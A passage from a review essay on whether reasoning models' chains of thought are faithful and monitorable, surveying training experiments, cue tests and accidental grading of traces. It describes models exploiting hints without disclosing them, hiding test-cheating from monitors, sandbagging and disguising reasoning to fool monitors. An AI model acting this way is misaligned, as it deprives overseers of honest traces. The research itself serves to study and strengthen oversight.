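Better probes would not solve the problem of comparing models from different companies. o4-mini and Claude Opus differ in pretraining data, size, fine-tuning and probably much else that neither company has published. Any of these differences could change how a model uses its reasoning steps.

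Comparisons within a family of models remove some of these differences. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted a flawed argument at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. Let $o$ be the model's normal output and $o'$ its output after the planted argument. The model passes if

$$\mathrm{RF}(o,o') = \mathbf{1}\big[\chi(o)=1 \,\wedge\, \chi(o')=1 \,\wedge\, \kappa(o,o')=1\big]$$

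Here $\chi$ is 1 if the trace and the answer support the same conclusion, or if the text explains why the conclusion changed. $\kappa$ is 1 if the planted argument changed the conclusion of either the trace or the answer. Suppose the planted argument is that the 20 lunch apples came from a separate delivery. A model passes if its trace follows this argument and it answers 29, but fails if its trace follows the argument and it then answers 9 without explanation.

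Across 12 open models and seven kinds of task, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning trace and the answer were inconsistent. Within a model family, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning could lower faithfulness even when accuracy was maintained. Basu and Chakraborty reported a drop of 10 to 14 points.

Part of that drop may come from models getting better at correcting errors. A model that writes "there was no separate delivery" and goes back to 9 has done what a user would want, but its conclusion is the same as before, so $\kappa$ is 0 and it fails. Reinforcement learning rewards catching mistakes, so it could lower the score this way. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since most failures in the benchmark were inconsistencies, and a model that openly corrects an error is consistent.

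### Measurements during training

Chen and colleagues also measured disclosure while training a model on outcome rewards. According to Young, disclosure rose modestly and then levelled off.

Their other training result is worse for the private-workspace argument. In some settings, reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit a hint because it led to reward, and the model disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. Young takes this as a sign that outcome-based training actively separates what a model does from what it writes. The figure alone doesn't establish that, because the disclosure rate may have been low from the start. But the result does show that a model can learn to depend on a cue under this training without learning to mention it, even though nobody graded the trace.

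Guan and colleagues tested successive checkpoints from two much larger runs at OpenAI, using early versions of o3 and the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a marked drop midway through the Codex Max run. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at this scale does not materially reduce monitorability, but notes that it has "only two datapoints".

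During the o3 run, scores fell on three of the simpler tests, which the average doesn't show. Two of these tests used multiple-choice questions with planted hints, and the traces on them also became shorter. The third tested whether the model would deliberately underperform when told that showing dangerous knowledge would stop its deployment. By the end of the run, o3 had almost stopped underperforming deliberately, so its scores on that test were mostly noise.

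The average combined three kinds of test. Some planted a cue. Others used maths and physics problems that experts believed could be solved only with certain theorems, and checked whether the trace of a correct solution mentioned one of them. A third group checked whether the monitor could spot misbehaviour, such as cheating on an impossible coding task. None of the tests altered the trace to see whether the answer changed, so the two runs are good evidence that traces stayed informative but very little evidence about whether the models relied on them.

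### What made traces easier to monitor

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for the cause of the early rise. They took two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and trained a separate copy of each model on every data mixture. Both models had already learned to write long traces, so the experiment tests how further reinforcement learning affects a reasoning model.

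They used GRPO, the same group-relative method that DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, with 16 attempts per question. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ scores correctness and $R_{\text{format}}$ scores whether the reasoning sits between the right markers. Neither depends on what the reasoning says. Four of the data sets covered maths, code, science and instruction following, in which the model must satisfy constraints that a program can check. Two mixtures combined all four, or all but instruction following. Each of these runs lasted 800 steps.

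To measure monitorability, they planted a professor's opinion, a leaked grading function or an answer obtained through unauthorised access, each pointing to a wrong option. A monitor model read the traces, and they scored its judgements with Guan and colleagues' g-mean². The table averages the gains over both models on science, code and general knowledge tests:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
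|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |

The method of calculating the gains exaggerates the pattern of a quick rise and a plateau. The early gain is the best score at any checkpoint in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the later gain is measured from that best score. If the scores varied only at random, the best of several would still be above the starting score, and later scores would be unlikely to exceed it. Some of the early rise is therefore probably an artefact. The differences between data sets are more trustworthy, because the same calculation applies to every row.

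Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its monitorability on science questions and lowered it much more on code. Adding instruction following to the other three data sets raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.542 to 0.633 and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.500. Xiong and colleagues also trained both models for 600 steps without instruction following and then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. These models peaked at 0.639 and 0.566, respectively, but they trained for 1,200 steps, compared with 800 for the others.

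Better task performance doesn't explain the gains in monitorability. Across checkpoints, task accuracy and monitorability were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied by subject and model. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on instruction following made it more monitorable but substantially worse at the tasks. Skill at following instructions didn't predict monitorability either. Training on instruction-following data seemed to help whether or not the model became good at following instructions.

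Xiong and colleagues then looked inside the models. They first measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the average is

$$H(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{H}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

In most cases, checkpoints with lower entropy were more monitorable. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 for the smaller model. One proposed explanation is that training narrows a model to a few regular patterns of reasoning, which a monitor can read more easily. This is possible, but reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy anyway, and two quantities that both drift during training will correlate across checkpoints even if neither affects the other.

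They also measured attention between the prompt, the trace and the answer. Monitorability rose with attention from the trace and the answer to the prompt, and tended to fall with attention from the answer to the trace. They conclude that the gains came mainly from sharper distributions and closer attention to the prompt "rather than stronger causal reliance on reasoning traces", and warn of a false sense of monitorability. For example, a trace could discuss the professor's remark in full because the model attends closely to the prompt, even though the answer comes directly from the prompt and not from the trace.

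The warning is a good one, but attention is weak evidence for it. Each token has a fixed amount of attention to spread over everything before it, so answer tokens that attend more to the prompt will usually attend less to the trace. A model may also use information from the trace while attending to it very little.

Xiong and colleagues also ran a more direct test, whose results partly conflict with the claim that reliance on the reasoning did not grow. They took drafts of reasoning from a larger model, changed the conclusion at the end and checked whether the trained model's answer followed the altered draft. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on monitorability also tended to follow the draft on most tasks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the relationship was positive on maths and mixed elsewhere. This intervention deserves more weight than attention patterns, but a model can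 pass by copying the last conclusion it reads and ignoring the earlier steps. The claim is therefore still open for Qwen3-4B and somewhat better supported for the smaller model.

### Traces that stop matching the answer

In at least one setting, outcome-based training has made a model's reasoning traces less consistent with its answers. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to count objects and judge spatial relations in images. The model received a reward of 0.1 for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, and 1 if the answer was also correct.

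At successive checkpoints, another model judged whether the trace's conclusion matched the final answer. Accuracy rose during training, but consistency generally fell, even on questions with nothing misleading in them. Adding geometry problems or examples with true and false captions to the training data did not prevent this. Consistency can fall while accuracy rises because the reward depends only on the answer. If a trace concludes that a chair is on the left but the model correctly answers "right", the attempt still earns full reward.

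Zhao and colleagues point out that their measure, consistency, is weaker than faithfulness. A model can write a trace that matches its answer without using the trace. A mismatch is more informative, because an answer that contradicts the trace's conclusion can't simply have come from that conclusion. A fall in consistency therefore suggests that the model relies less on its trace, though it doesn't measure that reliance.

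The tasks may explain why the result looks worse than the others, since rewarding only the answer is unlikely to select for useful traces on questions where traces don't help. Zhao and colleagues took five models that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model and made them skip their reasoning. Accuracy changed by two points or less on most benchmarks, and two of the models improved by five or six points on one set of multi-step questions.

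There are two further reasons not to generalise. Results varied a lot with the random seed, sometimes more than with the training data. Four commercial models, including o3 and o4-mini, were also much more consistent than the open ones, even when given misleading text. At least two of these four were also trained extensively with reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't necessarily produce this drift.

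### Which half of the argument survives

So far, the evidence supports the private-workspace argument's prediction about disclosure better than its prediction about reliance.

Reasoning models disclosed several kinds of cue more often than chat models did, and monitorability rose early in most of the training runs. Young's results allow a comparison of each model's private trace with the reply that users see. By a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of replies. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its replies. This pattern would be expected if models learn to be careful only in text that is graded, although a reply that gives little more than an answer letter has no room to mention a hint. Guan and colleagues report that in a few cases from their own training runs, text in a model's final response that seemed designed to fool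 a reward model misled their monitors.

However, privacy can't explain why the results vary. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, nobody graded the content of the trace in any run, yet monitorability rose by 0.20 with instruction following and by 0.07 with maths. The trace was just as private in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but they found almost no disclosure of hints that reliably led to reward.

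Chua and Evans suggest a broader explanation, which is that a model may do better if it writes down doubtful evidence and weighs it. A professor's opinion might be wrong, so comparing it with the model's own working can help. If a hint is always right, the model can use it without weighing it. This fits well with a study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young describes, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time on 445 logic puzzles. On this account, a model discloses a cue when discussing it helps with the answer, so an overseer would learn least about the most effective shortcuts.

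The evidence on reliance is much less favourable. The o4-mini figures are probably unsound. In Han and colleagues' comparisons within model families, reinforcement learning could lower the combined score, and in the vision-language runs it weakened the match between trace and answer. The two models trained with reinforcement learning in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' study seldom changed their first answer while reasoning, although one of them, QwQ-32B, disclosed cues fairly often. The best evidence in favour is that Qwen3-4B tended to follow an altered draft more as the model became more monitorable.

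One reason may be that the search for useful traces makes a model depend more on a step only if doing so increases its reward. When the model can already solve a problem in its activations, using the trace doesn't increase the reward.

Researchers could test whether models mention a cue because nobody grades their traces or because mentioning it helps them weigh it. They could train two copies of a model on outcome rewards alone, with a professor's opinion attached to every problem. The professor would be right half the time in one copy's data and always right in the other's. If the lack of grading explains disclosure, both copies should mention the opinion equally often, since neither one's traces are graded. If models mention the cue to help weigh it, the copy trained with the unreliable professor should do so far more often.

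## Training aimed at the trace itself

Unlike outcome-based training, a trace reward grades the content of the trace, for instance by giving a model extra reward when its trace mentions the professor's remark. The closest counterpart in think-aloud research is telling people what to report. A trace reward has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, whereas an instruction stops applying when the experiment ends.

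Suppose a model answers the apples puzzle from memory but writes 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9. Rewarding the trace could change the text, by teaching the model to write "I remember this one", or change the computation, by teaching it to get its answer from the written steps. It could also do some of both, or only teach the model wording that the grader scores highly.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to distinguish these outcomes. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), they trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiplication, two-step factual questions and questions with a misleading hint. A probe read the activations and estimated whether the model was using a particular strategy, such as adding up the partial products it had written. Let $B_{\text{INT}}$ be 1 if the probe detected the strategy and $B_{\text{CoT}}$ be 1 if the trace displayed it. The reward was

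$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \mathbf{1}[B_{\text{CoT}} = B_{\text{INT}}]$$

They used this reward for reinforcement learning and DPO, and also tried plain fine-tuning on traces that matched the probe. All three methods usually improved the match between trace and probe, but reinforcement learning generally improved it least.

On multiplication, training changed the computation. Among problems where the match had improved, altering the partial products in the trace changed the output 29% of the time before training and 72% after. Those figures exaggerate the change because the researchers selected these problems because they had changed, but the whole test set showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

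On the other two tasks, similar interventions had about the same effect before and after training, so the models had mostly changed what they reported. On the hint questions, Qwen3-8B changed most by no longer crediting hints that had not influenced its answer. A simple count of how often it mentioned hints would have scored this improvement as a decline. Training on the factual questions also helped with the hint questions, and vice versa, but neither helped with multiplication, so learning to report a strategy and learning to follow one seem to be different skills.

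The probe was right only 83% to 91% of the time, so a model could have learned to score well on it without changing its strategy. Hong and colleagues repeated the measurements with a different tool for each task and still found gains.

### When the trace reward conflicts with the task reward

The total reward in such training is a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(\text{answer}) + R_{\text{trace}}(\text{trace})$$

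The title of a 2026 paper by Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, names three ways in which the two terms can be related. The apples problem can illustrate them. Suppose the answer key is wrong, so the professor's 29 earns 1 and the correct 9 earns nothing. A trace reward then adds or subtracts 0.5:

| Trace reward | Answer 29, admit following the professor | Answer 29, hide it | Answer 9, no mention of the professor |
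|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In conflict: −0.5 for mentioning the professor | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent: +0.5 for writing in English | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Aligned: +0.5 for admitting a cue the model followed | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

When the rewards conflict, the model gets the most reward by following the professor and hiding that it did. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because a model that hides the professor's influence never incurs it. When the rewards are independent, the model has no reason to admit the influence rather than hide it. When they are aligned, admitting the influence gets the most reward, but the model still has no reason to give the correct answer.

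According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor that penalised unwanted content could make its traces less informative while the unwanted behaviour continued.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a reward is independent. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which reduces the reward when a model moves too far from the text it would originally have produced. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding task and asked them not to use the loopholes, but the models learned to use them during reinforcement learning. The traces were unfaithful in the model trained with a KL penalty and faithful in the one trained without it. This may be because the original model would rarely have written "I'll use the loophole anyway", so the penalty discouraged that admission.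 With only two runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Grading by accident

A company can also introduce a trace reward by mistake. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models that graded responses could also see the traces. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have affected monitorability much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

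OpenAI's main evidence was that letting the grader see the trace had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded traces and found no substantial change in the properties it examined. In all but one of those experiments, it graded more traces than it had accidentally graded for any released model.

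Redwood Research points out that this evidence could miss a change in rare but important content. Suppose that 0.1% of the graded traces mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader marked down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would apply to 1.5 attempts in 100,000. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn only to leave out such remarks. It would still have the goal, and its monitorability score would stay the same.

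The accident affected only a tiny share of a frontier training run, but Redwood Research suggests that this share, even scaled down for how weakly the grader responded to traces, could still exceed the reinforcement learning in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability degrades. It nevertheless puts the chance that the accident suppressed mentions of such goals at only about 3%, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused. That judgement depends partly on trusting OpenAI, which kept the scale of its training secret.

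Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed traces to grading in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research described this in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. Outside researchers therefore can't safely assume that a commercial model's traces went ungraded, even if the company intended to reward only the answer.

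### Training models to admit cues

Developers can also grade traces to make them more informative. The most direct approach is to train a model on examples that admit a cue's influence. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues call this verbalization fine-tuning in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). They took traces in which a monitor had missed a cue's influence, had a language model rewrite them to mention it, and trained the target model on the rewritten versions.

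After the fine-tuning, Turpin and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning in which new cues, absent from the fine-tuning, pointed to wrong answers that earned high rewards. *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a post for the company Scale AI, reports that the fine-tuning increased disclosure from 11% to 94%. This is a demanding test, because the model had a strong incentive to use the cues and no reward for admitting it. But a model that said in every trace that it had relied on a cue would score 100%, even if the cues had rarely changed its answers.

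Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, penalised false admissions as well. Let $x_h$ be a question with a cue, and $c$ and $y_h$ the model's trace and answer. Let $x$ be the same question without the cue and $y$ the model's answer to it. A second model $g$, the simulator, reads the first trace and predicts the second answer. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

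$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_h, c, y_h, x) = y\big]$$

If the trace attributes the answer to the professor, the simulator can predict that the model would otherwise have answered 9, but this prediction is wrong if the model would have answered 29 anyway. When a trace led to a wrong prediction, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

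On questions with two options, this method raised the monitor's g-mean by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. G-mean is the square root of the g-mean² score that Guan and colleagues use. The method also beat prompts that told the model how it would be tested. In a direct comparison, Hase and Potts found a gain of 27 points from their method and 5 from verbalization fine-tuning, though they ran both themselves.

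The models were trained on six kinds of cue and tested on six others as well, but the gains did not extend to cues against an option, such as a professor's statement that the answer 29 is wrong. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced its answer should mention these cues too. The models seem to have learned only to report cues that pulled them towards an option.

Hase and Potts also tried the method without cues, by having the simulator predict answers to related questions. For the apples problem, such a question might be what happens if the cafeteria uses 10 apples instead of 20. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. That gain doesn't prove the traces reflected the computation better, because a model could add information that helps the simulator but that the model didn't use for its own answer.

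### Three training methods on the same models

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three models to disclose when something in the prompt influenced them. They used three training methods, each on a separate copy of each model. The training data included useful evidence, suggested answers, requests to underperform and incentives to deceive.

For supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model received guidance to explain how it had used or rejected the added information. The student learned to reproduce the resulting traces without seeing the guidance. In on-policy self-distillation, the student wrote its own traces, and the frozen copy, which could see the guidance, supplied a target probability for each token.

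The reinforcement learning version relied on two judgements from another language model. One was whether the answer matched what the added information pushed towards, and the other was whether the trace cited that information as a reason:

| | Trace cites the information | Trace doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows it | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't | −2 | 0 |

The next table gives the average gain across three monitors on a 100-point scale. The first number comes from a score that makes a favorable assumption about which cases the monitor missed. The second comes from a stricter score that makes the least favorable one.

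| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.4 / 8.0 | 5.2 / 7.8 | 6.5 / 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 / 4.8 | 2.7 / 2.3 | 2.1 / 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 13.6 / 8.4 | 20.0 / 15.7 | 7.3 / 4.5 |

All three methods helped on average, and none was consistently the best. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the method, because fine-tuning made four passes through the data and the others made one. Fine-tuning also received more tuning effort, and each method learned from a different signal.

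In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to choose the main selling point for a VPN app that secretly collected data, and the prompt warned that the user might lose a promotion if the model left out privacy. Before training, the model wrote that it had to refuse to deceive anyone for the sake of downloads, but then recommended advertising privacy. In the examples after training, it made the same recommendation but cited the pressure for downloads or the promotion. These traces are more consistent with the answer. However, Fu, Li and colleagues did not alter the traces to test whether the answers depended on them, and they say their scores don't establish greater faithfulness.

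The reinforcement learning reward also gives a model 4 for deceiving someone and explaining why, but 0 for staying honest and ignoring the incentive to deceive. Training could therefore make the model deceive more often as well as more openly. The monitorability scores wouldn't reveal this, because a model that always gives in to the incentive and always admits it can score very well.

### Training answers to depend on the trace

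Other methods try to make the trace carry more of the information that determines the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger, rewards mutual information, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_i$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for each is

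$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{\pi}(o_i \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the output after its own trace, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of that probability over all $n$ traces, and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose the model writes two traces for the apples problem, one leading to 9 and one to 29. If the first trace gives the answer 9 a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the first trace earns log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the model answers 9 with the same probability after either trace, the reward is 0.

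Training concentrates on the less informative traces. It also limits how much the output after a given trace can change, so that the model can't easily give ordinary words a private meaning.

In one experiment, the starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to cheat on programming tests and keep the cheating out of its traces. A control run simply rewarded longer traces:

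| | Before | Mutual-information training | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Programs that work | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85 programs in 100 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less. To find out why, the researchers had one version of the model write code from the other version's traces. Most of the improvement came from the new traces, which the original model would also have turned into working code. So training mainly changed the plan the model wrote in its trace, and the program then followed that plan.

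Anwar and colleagues cut traces short to check how much the output relied on them. This reliance increased in both the programming experiment and one where GPT-OSS-120B had learned to conceal product defects from customers. The output also became more consistent with the trace in both experiments. Removing copies of the answer from the traces hardly affected how monitorable they were.

The evidence is weaker for models whose traces nobody had damaged first. They became easier to predict, but there is little evidence that they relied more on their traces. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from partial traces whether the response would be safe, and its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. But the trace's measured influence on the response did not increase. On graduate-level science questions, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces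 with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes which parts of an attempt can affect the weights during reinforcement learning, but leaves the reward unchanged. In its most successful version, CoT Gradient, only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the update. This is meant to stop the model from learning a shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer.

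One experiment trained the small model Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary outcome-based training made the model follow wrong guesses more often, but few of its traces contained the guessed number. This is some evidence against the idea that models write down an unreliable cue to weigh it, though a model this small may not have been able to weigh the cue that way. With CoT Gradient, the number appeared much more often.

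The researchers then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace. With ordinary training, changing it in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect on the answer. With CoT Gradient, changing it in the trace had at least roughly as large an effect as changing it in the prompt. This test is better evidence of a change in computation than counting how often traces mention the guess. But a model could pass it by writing the professor's number as its own result and copying that into the answer, without explaining where the number came from.

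A test on Qwen2.5-7B is more informative about disclosure. The model trained on maths problems without hints, then received wrong hints in the test. It followed them about equally often with ordinary training and with CoT Gradient. The rate at which it explicitly admitted following them fell over the course of ordinary training but stayed stable with CoT Gradient, even though CoT Gradient never rewarded admissions.

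### Improving one measure and testing the others

Some methods advertised as improving faithfulness improve something else. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives steps supported by the required documents more credit than other steps in high-scoring attempts and a smaller penalty in low-scoring ones. Across three sets of questions, this reduced false answers by an average of 4.7 percentage points compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods. But a model could recall an answer from memory, cite the right documents and still count as faithful.

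*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* has a similar problem, since its entailment score measures whether a trace supports a reference explanation. Its reinforcement learning reward also depended partly on whether the numbers in the trace were consistent, so the experiment did not test outcome-only training.

Even among genuine tests of reliance, training on one doesn't always help with another. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several traces for each question and scored them with one test. They then fine-tuned a model on the highest-scoring traces, or paired the highest- and lowest-scoring traces for DPO. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

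Four of the tests altered the text by cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake, replacing the trace with filler, or paraphrasing it. Training on one of these tests improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no consistent effect, about 36 of 72 would improve by chance. Training on the unlearning test, which removes a step from the model's weights, improved text-based measures more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The gains were small, averaging 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for fine-tuning, on measures that mostly run from −1 to 1.

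A model does well on the inserted-mistake test if a mistake in the trace changes its answer, and well on the paraphrasing test if a harmless rewording doesn't. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 comparisons. The same pattern would appear if training had simply made the model's answers easier to change.

Sun and colleagues also merged pairs of trained models by adding their weight changes together. For Llama 3.1 8B, one merged model improved greatly on all three tests that reward a change in the answer, with its early-answering score rising from 0.12 to 0.38. But its paraphrasing score moved from −0.022 to −0.040, further from the ideal of 0, a problem the other three tests don't detect. This loss is much smaller than the gains, so unstable answers probably don't explain all of the improvement.

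They left out cue tests because the results depend on how a judge identifies an admission. Their experiment therefore compares measures of reliance with one another and does not test whether training for reliance also increases disclosure. A follow-up could run a cue test on the same trained models, using several judges and counting both false and missing admissions.

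## Length, difficulty and the base model as rival explanations

Two models trained differently usually differ in other ways too. One may write longer traces or start from a stronger base model, or researchers may have tested it on harder questions. Any of these differences can change how much a model relies on its trace or how much the trace discloses, so an apparent effect of elicitation may have another cause.

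The choice of questions alone can change a faithfulness score substantially. With the same prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.49 on Ley and colleagues' early-answering test for algebra and 0.04 for common misconceptions. None of the demonstrations they tried changed any of its scores by more than 0.07. Testing one method on algebra and another on common misconceptions would therefore probably show a large gap even if the methods were equally good.

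### Problems that need written steps

The argument from necessity, which other researchers credit to Emmons and colleagues, explains why the task matters so much. If a problem takes more sequential operations than the model can carry out in one forward pass, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, whichever method led it to write. It also can't easily replace that result with unrelated text, because later passes would need it.

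METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a test of that last step in which a model had to solve a hard science question while making its reasoning appear to be about a different science. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not fool a monitor without a significant loss of accuracy. The same seems to hold for OpenAI's Astra, a much stronger model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may apply mostly to tasks that need little reasoning.

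This is good evidence that models rely on their traces when a problem is hard enough, but it applies only to the steps of the calculation. A chemistry calculation has to contain some chemistry, but it can leave out whatever led the model to choose that calculation over another. Someone who reads "23 + 6 = 29" can predict the model's answer but can't tell whether the model overlooked the 20 apples used for lunch or left them out to agree with the professor.

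*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a monitor can succeed only if the trace and the output share some information, but that shared information doesn't guarantee success. One reason is that a monitor may fail to extract something the trace contains, which the paper calls the information gap. In the apples example, even a perfect monitor would fail because the text doesn't contain the reason for the slip.

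Lewis-Lim and colleagues' cue tests also suggest that harder questions don't ensure disclosure. GPQA's graduate-level questions are much harder than CommonsenseQA's, so if needing the reasoning were enough to make models disclose cues, they should do so more often on GPQA. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did disclose the professor's opinion somewhat more often on GPQA, but both it and QwQ-32B disclosed the metadata cue less than half as often. Each rate is based on a different set of changed answers, so small differences mean little, but drops this large are the opposite of what we would expect if the necessity argument applied to disclosure.

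### Longer traces

OpenAI found in 2025 that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. The trend also appears within a single model when researchers vary its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering. The weights and questions stay the same across settings, so neither training nor difficulty can explain that part of the trend.

The simplest explanation is that more text gives a model more chances to mention something. This could account for a surprising amount of the difference between reasoning models and chat models. In Chua and Evans's study, DeepSeek-V3 disclosed the professor's opinion 7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 59% of the time. Suppose that any stretch of text as long as one of V3's traces has a 7% chance of mentioning the professor as an influence, independently of the other stretches. A trace twelve times as long would then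 mention him with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{12} \approx 0.58$$

A reasoning model's trace can easily be twelve times as long as a chat model's, which gives it more chances to mention a cue. But treating those chances as independent is crude, and extra length can only increase disclosure if the model already has some tendency to disclose. R1 almost never disclosed the influence of a user asking "Are you sure?", and its traces are unlikely to have been short only for that cue.

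More text can also make a model easier to monitor without making the answer depend on the trace. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint. The original trace stayed in the context, and the model could reason again before replying. Giving the monitor this new reasoning improved its predictions, especially for models running at low effort, and repeating the question improved them further. The new reasoning came after the answer, so it couldn't have changed how much the answer relied on the trace. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users but happen to reveal more in their traces.

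It might seem that researchers should therefore compare training methods only on traces of equal length. Whether they should depends on where the difference in length came from. In this invented example, training makes a model write short traces more often but doesn't change how often a trace of a given length discloses a cue:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traces that are long | 80% | 20% |
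| Disclosure in long traces | 80% | 80% |
| Disclosure in short traces | 40% | 40% |
| Disclosure overall | 72% | 48% |

The cue appears equally often in traces of equal length before and after training, but someone who reads this model's traces will find it much less often than before. Training caused the drop by shortening the traces, and matching for length would hide that effect. If the experimenters had instead shortened the traces by setting a lower token limit for the second test, the drop would not be evidence about training, and matching for length would be the right correction.

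Some training effects remain after allowing for length. In the programming experiment from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the mutual-information reward helped the monitor catch far more cheating than a reward for longer traces did. Anwar and colleagues also further trained a model that had become less monitorable because its traces had been compressed, and their reward made it more monitorable again. The base model can't explain either result, since it was the same throughout.

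Shorter traces don't always mean less disclosure. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, models trained to be brief still mostly acknowledged what had biased them. A model can acknowledge in one sentence that it followed a professor's suggested answer, so even a short trace can include the disclosure.

### Small models that think longer

A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can take place in the activations. OpenAI expected this to make larger models less monitorable at the same level of capability. But it also thought the opposite was possible, because small models may be worse at using a trace.

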